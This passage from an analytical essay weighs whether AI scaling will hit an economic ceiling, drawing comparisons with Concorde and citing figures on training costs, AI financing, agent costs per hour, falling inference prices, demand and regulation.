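| Computing per dollar | 1.4-fold |

Developers have to make up the difference between the first row and the last by spending more. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the cost of the systems that trained the leading models of 2024 at $4 billion to $5 billion each, and estimates that the computing power of such systems grows 3.55-fold a year. Dividing that by the improvement in computing per dollar gives cost growth of about 2.55-fold a year. Starting from $4.5 billion in 2024, a single system would cost $29 billion in 2026, $190 billion in 2028 and $1.2 trillion in 2030, roughly 1 percent of a year's world output. This growth rate can't last much longer than NASA's budget growth did in the 1960s.

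Power adds to the difficulty. A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026. By late October, Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, some of them unrelated to AI. Epoch AI expected these companies' capital spending to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth increasingly depends on borrowing.

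The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area could spread to others. It also said it was uncertain how much of the investment would turn into earnings.

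In one deal that can be called "circular", investors committed $34.5 billion for computing systems that Anthropic will lease for five years, and Broadcom, which profits from sales of these systems, backs $30 billion of the debt. Lenders charge 5.75 percent on most of the backed debt and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) treats the deal as evidence that a shortage of finance is unlikely to limit growth soon. The Bank's warning is compatible with that, since debt can sustain growth for several years and make an eventual stop more abrupt.

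Anthropic's losses have shrunk relative to its revenue. Epoch AI cites a projection that the company would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. Its securities filing showed an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. But the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, equal to about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate.

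### How long scaling can continue

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined four possible limits on training: electric power, chip production, data, and delays inside very large computing systems. It concluded that training runs of 2×10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 required, would probably be feasible by 2030. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, also forecasts that scaling will continue through 2030.

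Companies may not pay for further scaling even if it is feasible, and several of Epoch AI's other findings suggest slower growth before then. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertain returns deter companies from scaling up all at once. The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a system a thousand times larger would cost around $10 trillion, and overestimating its value would be ruinous.

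Two other sources of growth will run out. The first is the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year and supplied roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI finds that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that length around 2027. The second is the labs' share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of it in 2025, so their use could grow faster than the total. If their use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it within about three years.

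Returns to computing also diminish. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who studies AI's costs, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that each halving of a model's remaining error takes a million times as much computing. This corresponds to

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

where C is the amount of computing. With C growing fourfold a year, each halving takes ten years. This looks as discouraging as the drag on a supersonic aircraft, but small reductions in error have brought large gains in what models can do.

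An earlier forecast of diminishing returns was too pessimistic. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that raising a computing budget from $100 million to $1 trillion would increase the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests only from 75 to 90 percent. The record was already higher at the time, because users had found better ways to apply existing models. CSET had assumed the method would stay the same, like an estimate of the cost of faster flight that considered only propeller aircraft.

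### What AI agents cost as tasks lengthen

Running a model costs money every time, so selling it to more people spreads the cost of training but not the cost of running it. Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), asked how much agents cost for each hour of human work they replace. He took a METR chart of time horizon against spending and divided the cost at each point by the time horizon the model reached there.

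| | Task length | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | Any | $120 |
| Grok 4 | At its cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Near its limit | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 |

Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord concluded that METR's trend could become "the Formula 1 of AI performance", showing what is possible at any price while practical use falls further behind. He called the evidence moderate because the chart covered few models and probably overstated OpenAI's costs.

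Ord's method also inflates the hourly costs. His chart uses a spending limit per task, which has to be high enough to cover the longest tasks a model solves, but he divides it by the shorter 50 percent time horizon. METR's published data, priced at market rates, imply that GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks cost a median of only about $1.30. Across leading models, successes near the time horizon cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would be paid, with no upward trend. That figure may be somewhat low, since models tend to succeed at the cheaper tasks of a given length.

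Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons that AI agents may cost more to run. An agent may be doing a bigger job, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be getting more expensive relative to a person doing the same job. Only the second would lead to an economic ceiling, and METR's data show little sign of it.

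Long tasks could still become uneconomic through failure. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, builds on an earlier proposal by Ord that agents have a constant chance of failing at each stage of a task. If an agent repeats a task of length t until it succeeds, its cost relative to a person's is about

(c / w) · 2^(t/H)

where c is the agent's hourly cost, w the person's hourly pay and H the 50 percent time horizon. At 3 percent of human pay, the agent is cheaper for tasks up to five times its time horizon. A tenfold price cut extends that to about eight times, while doubling the horizon doubles the limit. Stakenborg argues that price cuts alone hardly matter, but extending the limit by two thirds is a substantial gain if prices fall that much in a year or so.

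### The falling price of a fixed capability

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues matched test results with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5-fold a year on science questions and 12-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was also about 5-fold, but it rests on so few models that the data are consistent with no improvement. Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

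Costs look more favorable when measured per token (a word fragment that models read or write). *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. But reasoning models use many more tokens per answer, so the cost of a finished task is a better measure.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, gives an example to compare with Concorde. To solve about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. The table prices o4-mini's tokens at $4.40 per million and GPT-5.2's at $14 per million. The aircraft rows show cruise fuel per seat from London to New York.

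| Fixed capability | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% on FrontierMath | $190 (April 2025) | $70 (December 2025) | −63% in 8 months |
| A seat at Mach 2 | 550 kg (1976) | 550 kg (2003) | None in 27 years |
| A seat at ordinary airliner speed | 210 kg (1970) | 124 kg (2019) | −41% in 49 years |

Even with the best lift-to-drag ratio that Küchemann's rule allows, Concorde would have needed about 365 kg of fuel per seat, only a third less than it actually used. If its fuel use had fallen by a factor of five each year, it would have needed less than a kilogram per seat after four years.

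Falling costs can make an economic limit temporary. If AI costs keep falling 5- to 10-fold a year, an improvement that is 100 times too expensive today becomes affordable in two to three years. Nobody could have expected the cost of Mach 3 travel to fall that fast.

However, prices may not keep falling if frontier models stop improving. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms and much less to hardware. Some of the algorithmic gain comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Without progress at the frontier, they would eventually run out of better models to imitate. Epoch AI adds that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and may do disproportionately well on benchmarks. In Gundlach and colleagues' science data, the price of achieving the lowest scores fell only 1.7-fold a year, so price declines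 may also slow as a capability ages.

New AI records do not always cost more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports tests in which models must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort, for about $48,000. At maximum effort it scored 62.7 percent and needed fewer moves, which cut the cost to $26,000. With software that let it reuse its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent at high effort for $19,000.

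AI has two further advantages over aircraft. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, so $10 billion in development costs spread over a billion users is $10 each, while every additional Concorde had to be built. AI also does part of the research that lowers its own costs. Lifland and colleagues attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic to AI. If algorithms improved 1.7 times as fast, a threefold yearly gain would become 6.5-fold, although a shortage of computing for experiments could prevent this.

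### Whether demand for intelligence saturates

Travellers' demand for speed weakened because there was less time left to save. Demand for AI has no such obvious limit, but the value of automating existing work can't exceed what that work now costs. Workers earn roughly half of the world's output, or more than $50 trillion a year. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's annualised revenue in February 2026 and Anthropic's in May add up to about $72 billion, or about 0.14 percent of what workers earn.

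Usage has grown faster than prices have fallen. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) reported that total spending kept climbing and that even record investment wasn't meeting demand for computing. In May, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply.

Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that customers will pay for ever-better models. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the two models scored the same on a general index. On coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher and used a third as many tokens, which kept the total cost about the same. So customers who paid the higher token price did not necessarily pay more for the finished work.

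Many customers may also decide that a cheaper model is good enough, as airlines decided the Boeing 707 was fast enough. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that the capability of a leading model from 2 to 12 months earlier is available for about 20 percent of a leading model's token price. But whether a cheaper model is good enough depends on the task. In the paper's main example, the cheap model lost to an eleven-week-old flagship on 14 of 23 tests. If routine work moves to cheap models, developers will have to fund frontier models with revenue from the hardest tasks.

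The time people spend checking an agent's work is another constraint. Suppose an agent costs $7 per attempt at a task that would take an engineer two hours, and it succeeds half the time. If the engineer costs $120 an hour and takes 20 minutes to check each attempt, each success costs (7 + 40) / 0.5, or $94, compared with $240 for the engineer alone. Making the agent free lowers the cost per success only to $80, while raising its success rate to 90 percent lowers it to $52. Customers who spend more on checking than on computing have good reason to pay for a more reliable model.

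Work that only people can do also limits the gain from AI, much as time on the ground limits the gain from a faster flight. If AI instantly did 80 percent of the work on a project, the project would still take a fifth as long as before. But a better model may be able to do some of the remaining 20 percent, whereas a faster aircraft does not reduce the time passengers spend in security queues.

### Demonstrated and deployed performance

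The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because people, organisations and laws change slowly however capable models become. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them. In an August 2024 survey they cite, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

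Sales have since grown faster than this argument suggested. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Evidence about results supports Narayanan and Kapoor better. American productivity figures show no boom on the scale of these sales, and none of the six models Hong tested met the standard of an employee. Companies can buy access to a model in a day, but reorganising work around it takes much longer.

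Slow adoption would not directly stop developers from improving models, but it could leave them without the money to continue. Anthropic's chip leases last five years. If AI took two decades to pay off, lenders would want their money back long before most of the benefits arrived.

### Regulation and public opposition

The ban on overland supersonic flight left the aircraft legal but closed many of the routes where it could earn money. Rules on the use of AI could have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* points out that the drugs that will reach the market through clinical trials by 2030 are already in development, so under current rules AI is unlikely to contribute approved drugs by then. A better model can't shorten a trial that has to observe patients for years. But software development and office work face few such rules, and revenue from them could fund further progress, much as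 ocean routes might have paid for Concorde.

Public opposition has so far focused more on data centres. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition in its first report, published in 2025, and another $98 billion in the second quarter of that year. Unlike a sonic boom, a data centre's noise and demand for power stay in one place, so a developer can build elsewhere and serve the same customers. Opposition would have to spread across many regions to cap capability, but it can raise costs well before that.

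Governments could also push in the other direction by paying for models that private customers would not, as the US government paid for Apollo. The results would probably last longer than Apollo's, because anyone with the files and enough chips can keep running a trained model, while NASA could not keep flying to the Moon cheaply after its budget fell.

### Signs of an economic ceiling

| Measure | Economic ceiling | Continued growth |
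|---|---|---|
| Best available model | Stops improving, although costly experiments still do better | Keeps improving |
| Best performance on a fixed budget | Catches up with the record | Rises along with the record |
| Agents' cost relative to people, at the time horizon | Climbs toward 100 percent | Stays low |
| Extra price for the best model | Shrinks as customers choose cheaper ones | Holds or grows |
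| Developers' computing budgets | Outgrow revenue, then fall | Grow no faster than revenue |

METR (2026) defines a measure of the lowest spending at which a model reaches a chosen score, which would help separate economic from technical limits. If the model could reach the next score only at a price nobody will pay, the ceiling is economic. If it could not reach that score at any price, the limit is technical, at least for that model.

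A fall in investment would not by itself show that better models were no longer worth building, because higher interest rates or a financial crisis could also cause one. Revenue is more informative. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144 percent in the second. Four quarters at that rate would multiply revenue 4.7-fold, slightly more than the fourfold yearly growth in its spending on computing. If quarterly growth stayed below about 41 percent, revenue would grow more slowly than that spending, and the company would have to slow the spending, raise prices or borrow more.
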